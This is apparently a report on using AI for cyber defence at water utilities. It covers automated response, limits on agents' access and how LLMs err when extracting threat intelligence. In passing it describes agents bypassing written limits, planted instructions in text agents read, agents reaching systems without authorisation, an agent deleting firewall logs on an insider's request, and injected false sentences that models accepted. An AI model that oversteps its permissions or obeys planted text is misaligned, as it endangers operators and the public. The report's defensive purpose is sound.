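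| Same, but with a full tank | 50% | $100,000 | $5,000 | 4.8% | Yes |

The rule can reject a boundary action or allow a control-system change. A block may not be worth the disruption if an intruder can get around it. Stopping the dosing pump may make sense when the tank is full, but the software would have to verify that the tank is full, that the valves are where the database lists them, and that the two sensors don't share a fault. If the tank is nearly empty, wrongly stopping the pump costs $400,000 instead of $5,000.

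Average dollar cost is also a poor way to account for injuries. Two actions can have the same average cost even though one has a small chance of poisoning people. A plant should rule out such an action on safety grounds before comparing costs, or require a person to decide.

C also depends on the quality of the approver, because it counts only the harm that the approver would have prevented. An approver who accepts every alarm prevents none, so waiting for that person only delays the response.

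### The case for more automation

Waiting is also a decision, and it can do more harm the faster the attacker moves. The scripts in the August 2026 warning let attackers build working tools with less skill and time than before. If each defensive step requires a phone call and each step of the attack takes seconds, the defender may still be explaining the first alarm when the intruder reaches the controllers.

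Small utilities have the most to gain from automatic action. At a plant with one IT person, an alarm at two in the morning may wait until seven, so requiring approval would give an intruder five hours before anyone responds. Suppose the longer wait raises L for the nearly empty tank from $100,000 to $1.6 million. The break-even probability for stopping the dosing PLC then falls from 80% to 20%, so an alarm with a 50% chance of being real would justify an automatic stop. A large utility with engineers on every shift could reasonably require approval for the same equipment.

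AI agents might also handle incidents that no fixed playbook anticipated. In *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response*, Gao, Hammar and Li (2026) built an agent that turns security logs into a response plan. They took a relatively small language model, with 14 billion parameters, and trained it further on 50,000 examples of incidents with worked answers. The agent tracks whether the defenders have contained the attack, established its scope, preserved the evidence, removed the attacker, hardened the system and restored service.

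At each stage, the agent proposes three actions, simulates three possible recoveries after each one, and picks the action whose recoveries score best on average. It also predicts which alerts should appear next. If the real alerts differ substantially, a second model, GPT-5.2, revises the guess about the attacker's tactics and the agent plans again. LLMs often suggest plausible but useless actions and lose track of earlier findings in a long incident, and this design addresses both problems.

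The test used four sets of recorded intrusion data from computer networks, including ransomware, web attacks and software exploits. The agent did not run on a live network or at a plant. Gao and colleagues report recovery up to 23% faster than with three general-purpose models, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3. They measured recovery time in units rather than minutes. Each action added one unit, an action that GPT-5.2 classified as superfluous added one more, and a plan that never reached full recovery counted as 20. All four systems failed about equally often, so the agent's advantage came from more efficient plans. The comparison models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better or worse.

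Several details limit how far the result applies to a plant. The agent took about 20 minutes on average to produce a five-action plan on a single high-end processor. That is faster than waiting until morning, but an on-call supervisor could probably answer sooner. The simulation also lets each of the six answers change only from no to yes, so an action can waste time but cannot undo progress or put under-treated water into the mains. A sample plan in the paper involves disconnecting an infected server, wiping its disk and upgrading the operating system on every server. Those steps are sensible in an office, but in a control room any one of them could leave the operators unable to monitor the process.

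The agent also did worst on normal activity. When predicting alerts, it scored 0.57 out of 1 on that activity, compared with 0.74 to 0.88 on the four most frequent kinds of attack. Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to false alarms, which follow no pattern. Most alarms at a plant are likely to be false, so an agent there would spend much of its time on the activity it predicts worst.

Speed and staffing are still good reasons to automate some tasks. But a utility with nobody on duty at night often also lacks an experienced security team to configure a SOAR platform, and the 2025 guidance advises organisations without such a team against using one. ASD's ACSC expects organisations that run these platforms themselves to assign several people to them full time. Outsourcing the service helps cover the hours, but outside analysts may miss subtle activity because they know the network less well.

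### Boundary actions approved in advance

A plant can get much of the benefit of automated response by approving a few actions at the network boundary in advance. For example, the shift supervisor and the control engineer can agree that software may close a contractor's connection when a listed trigger occurs. People still make the decision, but they have time to think, and they decide for a type of event instead of a single alarm. During an incident, they supervise the software and can reopen the connection if closing it was a mistake.

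Closing the connection is usually worth the risk of being wrong. Reopening it takes minutes, and the dosing PLC keeps running its program in the meantime. Closing it also stops an intruder from sending further commands by that route while the staff wake up and investigate.

Automatically closing the contractor's connection doesn't remove an intruder who has already reached the control network by another route, or repair an altered PLC program. The contractor may also be the only person who knows how to fix the PLC, so losing the connection in an emergency could cost far more than $200. An intruder who learns what triggers the closure could set it off to keep the contractor out. The works therefore needs another way to bring the contractor in, such as an emergency account that a supervisor can activate. A person should also review the first automatic closure before the software may make another.

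A simpler arrangement, which needs no detector, is to keep the contractor's connection closed by default, open it for an agreed maintenance window, and have it close automatically when the window ends. CISA reports that operators frequently restrict vendors' access this way. False alarms don't matter because the connection closes on a timer rather than on a judgement about who is attacking. This suits small utilities particularly well, since it works at night and needs little tuning.

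Some connections carry data that the process needs, so they shouldn't be closed outright. CISA suggests "soft segmentation" as a possible first step for these, using a carefully defined dividing point within the network. The waterworks might block new connections to the pumping station but leave existing control traffic alone. Operators and security staff have to work out beforehand which functions can continue under these restrictions, and for how long.

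For most plants, closing outside access by default and pre-approving a few further closures looks like the best compromise, though the case for it rests on engineering judgement and official advice rather than measured results from plants. A plant with several skilled people on every shift may not need the automatic closures, and one that controls distant sites remotely may have few connections it can safely close.

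### Limits in the network and the credentials

A written instruction such as "never change a controller" is a weak way to enforce the limits a plant sets on an AI agent's authority. ASD's ACSC warns in its guidance on agents that they may bypass such instructions to achieve their objectives. Attackers can also plant instructions in material that an agent reads, and a tool that reads threat reports constantly takes in text from outside. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems without authorisation.

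The guidance gives an invented example of a company that grants an agent broad write access so that it can install updates. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the insider has no authority over them. Better instructions might have prevented this, but an account without permission to delete logs would have prevented it whatever the insider asked.

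The plant can use its network to limit the AI tool to reading and recommending. A computer inside the control network copies readings and equipment records to an intermediate server, and the AI tool works from that copy. CISA and ASD's ACSC prefer this arrangement, with one-way transfers and audited holding areas where data has to cross into business networks, so that the AI system does not become a persistent route for attackers. A firewall rule can enforce the one-way flow, but a data diode, whose hardware passes signals only one way, enforces it even if an intruder takes over the computers on the office side. If someone then tricks the AI tool into sending a command to the dosing PLC, the command cannot reach it.

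One-way transfer can leave the copy minutes or hours out of date, which matters during a fast incident. It also doesn't prevent harm from bad advice, because an operator can still enter a wrong set point from a recommendation.

Boundary actions do require some access, and here the credentials set the limit. The works can create an account on the firewall that closes one named connection and does nothing else. The account cannot reopen the connection, add new rules or touch the control network. If an attacker takes over the software, the worst they can do with that account is to close the contractor's access at a bad moment. ASD's ACSC recommends several measures that support this:

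- Agents cannot change their own permissions or write to the logs that record their actions.
- The system checks authorisation at every request, since a decision made once at start-up may be out of date.
- Credentials for high-impact actions are issued only when needed.

The AI needs no credentials for control-system changes, because the operator makes each change from their own account after the approver agrees, and the log shows who made it. If a plant gives AI some control, CISA and ASD's ACSC want the logs to identify the AI separately from any human user or ordinary machine, so that investigators can tell their actions apart.

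Many plants would first have to find out what access their AI already has, since respondents to the SANS Institute's survey on AI threats did not always know. Some of it may have come with other products, because vendors now build AI into OT devices, some of which may need an internet connection to work. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and negotiating contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features and let the operator switch them off.

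## How AI produces threat intelligence and where it errs

A tool that is only allowed to read and recommend can still mislead the people who act on its output. That output goes through several steps before an approver sees it, and an early mistake can look convincing by the last step. Researchers have tested many of these steps, but usually on general threat reports rather than reports about control systems.

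### From article to summary

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes the daily work of professional threat analysts at a large technology company. Software collects articles from the web, and the analysts discard the irrelevant ones and rank the rest by urgency. For each incident they keep, they look for further sources and draft a report, adding indicators, attackers' methods and protective measures as they find them. One incident typically takes several hours, which helps explain why companies want an LLM to do the work.

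A tool at the waterworks would first have to pick out the August 2026 warning about Siemens controllers from everything published that week. Chen and colleagues use a priority scale that puts nearly every kind of industrial control system incident in the top category, so a tool that recognised the subject should rank the warning highly.

The tool would then extract the facts a defender can use, such as the attackers' name, the techniques they used and the vulnerabilities they exploited. Most publicly known vulnerabilities have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of software flaws. Developers typically give the LLM the report and a form with one field for each kind of fact. If the report is very long, the tool can split it into overlapping pieces and merge the answers.

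Security companies describe the same technique in different words, so the tool next maps each technique to a standard label. The usual catalogue of labels is ATT&CK, published by the US non-profit MITRE, and it has a separate version for industrial control systems (ICS). In ATT&CK for ICS, an attacker who raises the chlorine set point is using Modify Parameter, and one who sends a false reading to the operator's screen is using a form of Unauthorized Message. Some tools first search the catalogue for similar entries, then have the LLM choose among them. Tools have had less supporting material to draw on for the industrial version. *Cyber Knowledge Completion Using Large Language Models* (2024) reported that some enterprise techniques had cross-references to other catalogues, while industrial techniques had none.

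The next step is to compare the report with the plant's own asset list. This is mostly ordinary database work if both use the same names, but often they don't. A warning might refer to the S7-1200 family, while the asset list has only "dosing PLC, building 2" and an order number. An LLM can suggest that this PLC is an S7-1200. Whether the warning applies may still depend on the firmware version and on who can reach the PLC from outside, and the list may record neither.

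Finally, the LLM drafts a summary for the analyst and the control engineer. (Some tools also draft response plans, which raise separate problems.) If the tool chose the wrong technique or matched the wrong PLC, the error will read as fluently as the rest of the summary.

### Precision, recall and calibration

Suppose a report on one intrusion mentions ten vulnerabilities. The attackers used only two of them, and the other eight appear in a passage about older attacks. An AI tool lists eight vulnerabilities, including the correct two.

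- Precision is the share of listed items that are correct: 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25.
- Recall is the share of correct items that the tool listed: 2 ÷ 2 = 1.

A more cautious tool that lists only one vulnerability, correctly, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The first tool gives the analyst six false leads to rule out. The second misses a vulnerability that the attackers used, and the analyst cannot tell from its output that anything is missing. Some studies combine precision and recall in an F1 score, which is high only when both are high.

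A tool is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. The first tool is right only 25% of the time, so if it reports 90% confidence for all eight vulnerabilities, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.65. Researchers usually group answers by confidence, measure the gap in each group and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. This average is called the expected calibration error, and the best score is 0.

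Poorly calibrated confidence scores may still be useful for ranking. If the tool gave the two correct vulnerabilities 95% and the other six 88%, the scores would be badly misleading as probabilities, but an analyst who started with the highest scores would still find the correct vulnerabilities first.

### Longer reports, more false leads

Early results for LLMs looked good partly because the tests were easy. In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) found that several published precision figures of 0.83 to 0.89 came from inputs of only 18 to 106 words. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2 on 350 real reports, which averaged 3,009 words and covered 86 attacker groups.

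With no worked examples in the prompt, the models named the right group 87 to 89% of the time. They found 87 to 90% of the vulnerabilities, but about three in ten of those they listed were wrong. Only 53 to 68% of the entry methods they listed were correct.

Adding examples to the prompt improved precision on vulnerabilities but made the models slightly worse at naming groups. Further training on similar reports raised Gemini's precision on methods of entry from 0.68 to 0.89 but lowered GPT-4o's precision on groups from 0.87 to 0.68.

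Mezzi and colleagues also put each question to the models ten times, using the settings that should make answers most repeatable. The scores still varied slightly. The intervals they calculated were at most 0.02 wide for extraction and 0.06 for questions the models answered from memory, without a report. But these intervals describe average scores, which can stay steady while individual answers change.

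Calibration was a bigger problem, though it could be tested only on GPT-4o. When given no examples, the model had an expected calibration error ranging from 0.13 for methods of entry to 0.28 for vulnerabilities. Further training raised the error for identifying campaigns from 0.25 to 0.48. The models were also far less accurate when answering from memory than from a report. From memory, they found at most 17% of the vulnerabilities a group had exploited, so asking a chatbot is a poor substitute for reading the report.

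Newer models have not solved the problem. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested two cheap recent models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, on the same collection, with the more expensive GPT-6.1-Sol as a comparison. The test covered 354 attack campaigns described in 315 distinct reports. Recall was 0.81 to 0.99, but precision was only 0.03 to 0.34. GLM-5.3-Flash listed about 15 vulnerability identifiers per report, when at most two counted as correct. GPT-6.1-Sol showed the same pattern, with recall of 0.90 and precision of 0.06 on vulnerabilities.

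The two studies scored answers differently, so the drop in precision since the earlier audit doesn't mean that models have become worse. Qian compared everything a model extracted with an answer key that lists only the main items for each campaign, so a model lost marks for reporting a real but secondary vulnerability.

Chen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when they tested triage on 488 articles. Working from short descriptions, GPT-4o kept 99% of the relevant articles, but only 36% of the articles it kept were relevant. When they supplied the full text instead, precision fell for all four models, to 30% for GPT-4o. The extra text seems to have made the models more likely to accept an article.

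### Real names from the wrong incident

Qian also examined the types of wrong answers. Two LLMs from other companies labelled a sample of 360 extracted items, and a third settled their disagreements. The table gives the results, weighted to represent the full set. Its examples are invented.

| What the extracted item was | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the report, but not part of this incident | 65.6% | A vulnerability from a passage on last year's attacks |
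| Part of the incident, but not in the answer key | 19.9% | A second vulnerability that the attackers also used |
| Correct | 10.0% | The main vulnerability that they used |
| In the answer key, but apparently not part of the incident | 2.7% | A vulnerability that the key may include by mistake |
| Without support in the report | 1.2% | An invented CVE number |
| Unresolved, or linked to the wrong thing | 0.6% | A name in a sentence too vague to settle |

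Qian describes background mentions as 65.6% of false positives (wrong answers) and unsupported items as 1.2%, but the column adds up to 100% only if correct items are included. Without them, the shares would be about 73% and 1.3%. Either way, the models rarely invented anything, and most of their errors came from attaching a real name from the report to the wrong incident.

Searching the source for each name would therefore have missed almost all of these errors. Suppose a warning about Siemens PLCs mentions Triton as historical background. A tool might list Triton as part of the new campaign, then match it to a plant's Triconex safety controllers and mark them as targets. An analyst who searches the warning for "Triton" will find the name, but must read the paragraph to see that the warning doesn't cover the safety controllers.

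Chen and colleagues class another error as a hallucination. A model found a commit ID, which identifies a saved version of source code, and reported it as the fingerprint of a malicious file. The two look alike, and the model did not invent the string, but searching a plant's computers for it would waste time.

The evidence that models gave for their answers was also often hard to trace. In the strictest of Qian's comparisons, it closely matched text in the report only 24 to 40% of the time. Some mismatches were harmless. For instance, a model might return the standard label "Spearphishing Link" where the report described a malicious hyperlink in an email attachment.

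### Which facts cause the most trouble

Models extract indicators much more accurately than they assign ATT&CK techniques. In the drafting tests by Chen and colleagues, 69 to 88% of the indicators that models extracted were correct. For techniques, precision was only 18 to 35% and recall 14 to 23%. An indicator is usually a string in the text, but a model often has to infer a technique from a description of what the attackers did.

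In one evaluation, AI-generated explanations of how an attack worked were more accurate than AI-generated profiles of the attackers. On a five-point accuracy scale, GPT-4o scored 3.5 on root causes and 1.5 on attackers, while o3-mini scored 4.6 and 3.7. An LLM assigned these scores after researchers had adjusted the LLM's instructions until it agreed with human experts more than 95% of the time. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may do better.

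Chen and colleagues also built a tool that checks a model's output against outside databases and incorporates feedback from experts. They report that it raised indicator precision by 26 percentage points, but their detailed results show gains of only about 2 to 5 points. For attack techniques, o3-mini's precision rose from 0.35 to 0.42 while its recall fell from 0.18 to 0.16. The tool sometimes found details that people had missed. In one case, it found that many of the MikroTik devices affected by an attack came with a built-in administrator account and a blank password, which the attackers had exploited. One expert had read several articles about the attack without spotting this.

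Models can also return too few indicators. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) describes a test on 45 logs from sandboxes, isolated computers on which analysts run malware to see what it does. The logs averaged about 33 labelled indicators each, and a model returned roughly 10 per log. Many of the indicators were nearly identical file paths from a single action, so some omissions may not matter. Still, a tool that returns too many indicators from long reports may return too few from logs, so a plant that uses it for both needs to test it on each.

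Errors also arise when sources disagree, which tests on one report at a time can't reveal. Meng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Vulnerabilities of LLM-Assisted Cyber Threat Intelligence*, sorted failures from a wide range of tasks into three families. With general-purpose models, including GPT-5, they found:

- contradictory knowledge in about 36% of cases, often because reports conflicted or an old one was out of date
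- poor generalisation in about 34%, particularly to new kinds of attack
- misleading associations in about 20%, such as blaming the QakBot malware for traffic that really came from IcedID because the indicators looked similar

One case can belong to several families, so adding the percentages would count some cases more than once. In one example of contradictory knowledge, news accounts conflicted on whether US agencies had blamed Iran for the August attacks.

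### What confidence can and cannot do

Reviewers with time to check only some of a tool's output might start with the items rated with the most confidence. The simplest way to rank items is to ask the model for its confidence in each, but this worked poorly in Qian's test. The models' stated confidence averaged above 80%, while only 5 to 32% of their answers were correct. The expected calibration error reached 0.94 on vulnerabilities.

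Repeating the question was more useful. Qian ran each extraction five times with some randomness and counted how often each item reappeared. Of the attacker groups that DeepSeek-V4-Flash named, 32% were correct, compared with 50% of the three-tenths that reappeared most consistently. For vulnerabilities, accuracy rose from 5 or 6% to between 17 and 19%. Ranking items this way helps a busy analyst, but most of the high-ranked vulnerabilities were still wrong. The very top of a list can also be unusually inaccurate. In one ranking of attacker groups, 11 of the first 13 items were errors.

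Qian then tested whether confidence would fall when the report contained something false, adding one sentence in the report's style for each of 45 test items. When the sentence falsely claimed that the attackers had exploited a vulnerability, DeepSeek-V4-Flash accepted the claim in 95.6% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in all of them. A false statement about who was responsible misled the models in 73.3% and 95.6% of cases, respectively. Even when Qian wrote explicitly that the vulnerability was unrelated to the incident, DeepSeek-V4-Flash included it in 26.7% of cases and GLM-5.3-Flash in 4.5%.

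The models' stated confidence was as high for the false vulnerabilities as for the true ones. The false ones also reappeared in about 89% of repeated runs, so rerunning the models did not help identify them either.

The result shows that these confidence scores measure how consistently a model draws an answer from the text. They cannot show whether the text is true, so they would not reveal an author's honest mistake or a planted lie. A human analyst with nothing else to read might also believe a false statement if the report asserted it plainly.

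Asking the same model to check its answers did not reliably help either. When Qian asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash whether each item was relevant to the incident, it accepted 93.3% of the correct items and 92.5% of the wrong ones that appeared in the report. GLM-5.3-Flash did better, accepting 87.1% of the correct items and 50.1% of the wrong ones. A model's confidence can help decide which items a person reviews first, but the person still needs other evidence to decide what is true.

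The exact percentages in Qian's paper may not hold elsewhere. It is a single-author preprint, and LLMs labelled the sample instead of people. The two main labellers' agreement on relevance was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, or 0.79 without the borderline cases. The scoring was deliberately strict, most of the reports date from before 2022, and the false-sentence test did not include the expensive model. The main explanation is more secure, because Mezzi and colleagues had also attributed errors to irrelevant material in long reports. Background mentions were again the largest group, at 51.2%, in a smaller set of reports from 2022 to 2025.

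### Explaining industrial network traffic

AI can also produce intelligence from a plant's own data. In *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems*, Kong, Youssef and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to examine messages in Modbus, a common language for industrial devices. Their software reduces each message to a short code that gives its direction, command type, device, length, timing and any error. GPT-4o labels the message normal or critical. In response to a second request, it picks out the parts of the code that support the label, but it is not allowed to change the label.

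On one public dataset, GPT-4o identified every critical message and classified 98.2% of all messages correctly. The best conventional detector, trained on labelled examples from the same data, classified 99.9% correctly. GPT-4o scored higher on a second dataset, but that comparison is hard to rely on because the published scores imply that the proportion of critical messages differed between detectors, even though the test set should have been the same.

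Even the first result looks less impressive once false alarms are counted. More than half of the test messages were critical, a far higher share than on an ordinary day at a plant. The published scores imply that GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 4% of normal messages. If a control-room computer polled the dosing PLC once a second, that rate would produce more than 3,000 false alarms a day from the requests alone.

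Kong and colleagues also tested whether the explanations reflected what had determined the label. The label stayed the same in about 96% of cases when they kept only the parts GPT-4o had cited, and changed in 73% when they removed those parts. The explanations therefore usually identified something that affected the model's decision, but the decision could still be wrong.

The code also omits the value that a command writes, so a command to set chlorine to 1.0 milligram per litre could look identical to one that sets it to 3.0. The explanation might correctly cite a write command at an unusual time, but the analyst would still have to find out whether the new set point was dangerous. Kong and colleagues did not test the explanations with analysts.

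### Industrial techniques, and the gap for OT reports

In *Digital Twin-Assisted Mapping of ICS Telemetry to ATT&CK for ICS*, Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026) tried to identify attack techniques from process readings. They used recordings of attacks on an experimental water-treatment plant, along with a digital twin, a software model that tracks the plant's state. GPT-5-mini received descriptions of changes at the plant and chose from the eight ATT&CK entries that a search had ranked most similar.

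The recordings contained ten attack episodes detectable in the data. In the main run, GPT-5-mini found seven of them and reported 66 false ones. Without the twin's information about how parts of the plant were connected, it again found seven but reported 119 false ones. Two repeat runs of the full system found five and seven episodes. The differences in the main run were not statistically significant, and the twin's advantage did not appear in two other datasets.

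The scoring was demanding, since an answer had to give the right technique, equipment, process stage and time. The task is also harder than reading a report, because plant data shows effects more clearly than causes. For example, a record that a valve opened doesn't show who sent the command. When Kampourakis and colleagues asked the model to link episodes into a sequence, some of its earlier mistakes led it to connect episodes in plausible but unsupported ways.

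*CritBench* (2026) tests other industrial skills with 81 tasks in digital electrical substations, ranging from interpreting protocol data to manipulating the physical process. These skills are useful to measure, but they differ from reading a warning and deciding whether it applies to a plant.

None of the results above shows how accurately a model extracts facts from OT reports or matches them to a plant's asset list. Mezzi and Qian's answer key covers attacker groups, vulnerabilities and methods of entry, but not PLC models or firmware versions. Chen and colleagues' scores combine industrial incidents with all the others. The closest result for matching is from Meng and colleagues, who measured an F1 score of 0.82 for GPT-5 in identifying affected systems. A plant would still have to match those systems to its own equipment.

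Performance on OT reports could be better or worse than these figures suggest. Official advisories often list affected products and versions in a regular format, which should make extraction easier. Matching advisories to a site's asset list may be harder, because an old list can omit a replacement controller or give the wrong firmware version. A missed match would be especially hard to notice because the tool would report that the warning did not apply.

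## Checking an AI-produced report before using it

LLMs mostly make mistakes by attaching real names to the wrong incident, so a reviewer has to read the original report, not just search it. The reviewer also needs evidence from outside the report, including what equipment the plant has and who can access it.

### Six steps, cheapest first

The security analyst does most of the checking. The control engineer, who is often harder to reach, looks mainly at what the analyst could not rule out.

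1. Open the source behind each claim. The analyst finds the original publication, rather than a news article about it, and locates the passage that supports the claim. The analyst also skims the rest for anything the tool left out. Sometimes a tool never processes a report at all. In one round of Qian's tests, an AI provider's content policy blocked the material on 15 attack campaigns.
2. Decide whether the claim concerns this attack or is background. The analyst reads the whole paragraph and the heading above it. Older dates, comparisons with earlier campaigns and lists of related flaws all suggest background.
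3. Look for a second source that does not copy the first. The analyst traces each further account back to its evidence, so two articles that quote the same advisory count as one source. A manufacturer that examined the affected device would count separately, and so would the plant's own logs. Security companies often give the same attackers different names, which can hide agreement. Qian, for instance, had to treat Winnti Group and APT41 as one group to score answers fairly.
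4. Separate observation from inference. The analyst marks what somebody saw, such as a login or an altered file, and what they concluded from it. If the conclusion concerns the physical process, the control engineer judges whether a worn part or routine work could explain the same observation.
5. Ask whether the plant has the named device, version and exposure. This step needs the control engineer, because the asset list may be wrong. The engineer confirms the model and firmware version and explains what depends on the device, while the analyst works out who can reach it over the network. They should also recheck a few warnings that the tool marked as irrelevant, since a missed match leaves nothing to review.
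6. Set an expiry date. The analyst chooses a date on which the entry lapses unless someone renews it. A network address might get two weeks and a description of an attack method a year. A match to a device also lapses when the engineer replaces the device or updates its firmware.

At a utility with no control engineer on staff, the company that maintains the controllers can do the fifth step.

### Fifteen vulnerabilities and one match

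Suppose a security company publishes a long report on an attack at a food factory, and the waterworks' AI tool extracts 15 vulnerabilities from it. The tool labels each one "exploited in this attack" with at least 90% confidence. The details are invented, but the proportions are realistic for a long report.

| Step | What the reviewers find | Set aside | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the source | All 15 identifiers appear in the report | 0 | 15 |
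| 2. This attack or background | Eleven come from a history of earlier attacks and a list of general advice | 11 | 4 |
| 3. Second source | The manufacturers' own investigations confirm two; a news article lists all four but cites only the original report | 0 | 4 |
| 4. Observation or inference | Logs show the attackers using the two confirmed vulnerabilities; the company merely suspects the other two | 2 | 2 |
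| 5. Device, version, exposure | One affects a router that the works does not own; the other affects the dosing PLC, which a contractor can reach remotely | 1 | 1 |
| 6. Expiry | The entry lapses after 90 days, or when the PLC gets new firmware | 0 | 1 |

In this example, every identifier appears in the source, so opening it eliminates none of the vulnerabilities. Many reviewers would be tempted to stop there. Searching for a second source eliminates none either, because a claim can be true before anyone else confirms it. But the search strengthens the case for two of the vulnerabilities and keeps reviewers from wrongly counting the news article as support for the others. The two that the company only suspects go on a watch list in case better evidence appears.

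A careless check could have led to changes across much more of the plant. Five of the 15 vulnerabilities affect products on the waterworks' asset list, so a reviewer who looked for each identifier in the report and each product on the list would find five apparent matches. The works might then order emergency updates for the dosing PLC, the intake PLC, the operator screen, the database of past readings and the high-chlorine cut-out.

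Four of those updates would have nothing to do with the attack. Updating the cut-out, which limits an overdose, would also mean retesting it at a time when staff believe an attack is likely. Some of the updates might still be worthwhile as planned maintenance. The report supports only restricting the contractor's connection to the dosing PLC now and scheduling the PLC's firmware update for the next outage.

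### Two false alarms at utilities

People made the same mistakes long before LLMs. On 8 November 2011, a repairman working on a failed pump at a small water district near Springfield, Illinois, found a connection from a Russian address under a contractor's username in the control system's logs. Fox News, citing Wired, reported that the information went to the Environmental Protection Agency and then to the state's terrorism and intelligence centre.

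Two days later, the centre issued a note titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that someone in Russia had caused the control system to switch on and off until the pump burned out. A blogger gave the note to reporters, and the story spread as possibly the first successful cyber attack on US infrastructure.

ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, heard about the note on 16 November. It examined a log file, then sent a team to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more evidence. ICS-CERT's *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011), published on 23 November, said that the team and the FBI had found no evidence of an intrusion or of stolen credentials. ICS-CERT wrote that the original note was based on "raw, unconfirmed data".

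The contractor, Jim Mimlitz, had been on holiday in Russia that June when someone from the water district phoned and asked him to check some data. He logged in, looked at it and gave his advice. He told the Associated Press (2011) that "a quick and simple phone call" would have cleared up the matter.

Separating observation from inference would have caught this error. The logs showed a connection from Russia in June, and the pump failed in November. The claims that someone had stolen the password and that the connection had damaged the pump were inferences. A call to Mimlitz would have disproved the first. A control engineer could have questioned the second by asking how a login would burn out a pump five months later. A delayed attack is possible, so the gap was a reason to doubt the claim but didn't disprove it. Looking for independent sources would also have helped, since the news stories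 all traced back to one log and one note.

The 2016 alarm at Burlington Electric, a city-owned utility in Vermont, started with a government list of indicators. On 29 December, the Department of Homeland Security asked utilities to look for network addresses and other traces that it associated with Russian hackers. The utility's staff loaded the list into their scanning system, general manager Neale Lunderville told Hackett (2017) in *Hear the ‘Hacked’ Vermont Utility Manager In His Own Words*. The next morning, an employee opened his Yahoo email, and his computer connected to one of the listed addresses. Staff took the computer off the network and alerted the federal authorities.

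After someone in government leaked the incident, the Washington Post reported that Russian hackers had penetrated the US electricity grid. The laptop involved was on the business network and had no connection to the grid systems. Hackett (2017), in *What the Washington Post's Hacked Electrical Grid Report Got Wrong*, could not establish whether officials had passed on false information or reporters had made false assumptions.

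The utility also overstated its finding at first. On 30 December, Burlington Electric Department (2016) announced that it had "detected the malware" in one laptop. The next day, it referred only to a type of internet traffic that federal officials had also seen elsewhere in the country. The scanning system had recorded a connection to an address, and the malware was inferred from that connection.

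That inference was weak because many of the addresses had ordinary uses. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Vermont utility apparently not a target of Russian hacking*, at least 30% of them belonged to commonly used services, such as public proxy servers and servers run by Amazon and Yahoo. Robert Lee of Dragos pointed out that a server used by Russian spies one year might be used by "granny's bake shop" the next, which is a good reason to give listed addresses expiry dates. A Homeland Security official defended the list, arguing that Russian hackers deliberately hide in legitimate traffic, so companies should search their logs for these addresses and investigate any matches.

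Both points are reasonable if a match is only a reason to investigate. The government's report warned that some traffic from the addresses might be legitimate. An AI tool could easily omit that warning if its output form has a field for each address but none for a caution about the whole list. The analyst would then see a table of addresses that all appear hostile.

Investigators later found that the laptop contained Neutrino, a package of tools that criminals commonly use to deliver malware. It did not appear to be connected with the Russian operation. It was evidence of a different and much more ordinary problem, but a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for confirmation of the original alarm.

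### Grading the source and the content

The Admiralty scale grades the source and the information separately, because a claim can be true or false whether its publisher is careful or unknown. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) date the scale's use in defence and security to the 1940s. The grades below follow the wording in *Admiralty Scale*, a machine-readable version for sharing threat intelligence.

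| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Any letter for the source can go with any number for the claim. An anonymous post about a new attack method might be F1 if it matches the plant's own logs and another utility confirms it. The Illinois note came from a government centre, so a B might have been fair, but its claim of a Russian intrusion deserved no better than a 3 until someone had called the contractor. F and 6 mean that the reviewer lacks the information to judge, so a claim graded F6 may still turn out to be true.

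The letter usually applies to a publisher and the number to a single claim. *Reliability and Confidence*, part of the manual for the threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI, bases a source's reliability on its technical capabilities or its history. Plant staff can agree on letters for their regular sources in advance and spend their time during the check on the numbers.

An AI tool that summarises a report only passes on its claims, so the reliability letter applies to whoever published the original. If the tool makes its own inference, such as which plant the attackers will choose next, the letter applies to the tool. That letter should start at F until the plant using the tool has a record of how often the tool's inferences were right.

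The scale's criteria are vague enough that two analysts can grade the same report differently, and people tend to let one grade influence the other. Many reports are said to end up as B2, which sounds positive without committing anyone. It helps to put a sentence of explanation beside each grade, such as "3, because only the log supports it and nobody has reached the contractor".

A model's stated confidence cannot replace either grade, because the letter depends on the publisher's record and the number depends on evidence outside the report. An LLM that had read only the Illinois note could have summarised it accurately and still reported a Russian intrusion with 98% confidence. Stated confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, as the earlier tests found. If a plant records it, it should go in a separate field so that nobody mistakes it for a grade.

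### Reports written to deceive

An attacker may also want to mislead defenders. A convincing false report of a flaw could persuade plant staff to switch off a useful protection, or keep them busy while the real attack happens elsewhere. Ranade and colleagues showed in *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021) that even GPT-2, an early LLM, could write plausible false intelligence after some further training. Professional threat hunters were about as likely to believe the false text as genuine text. The researchers also used the false text to corrupt a database that other security tools relied on.

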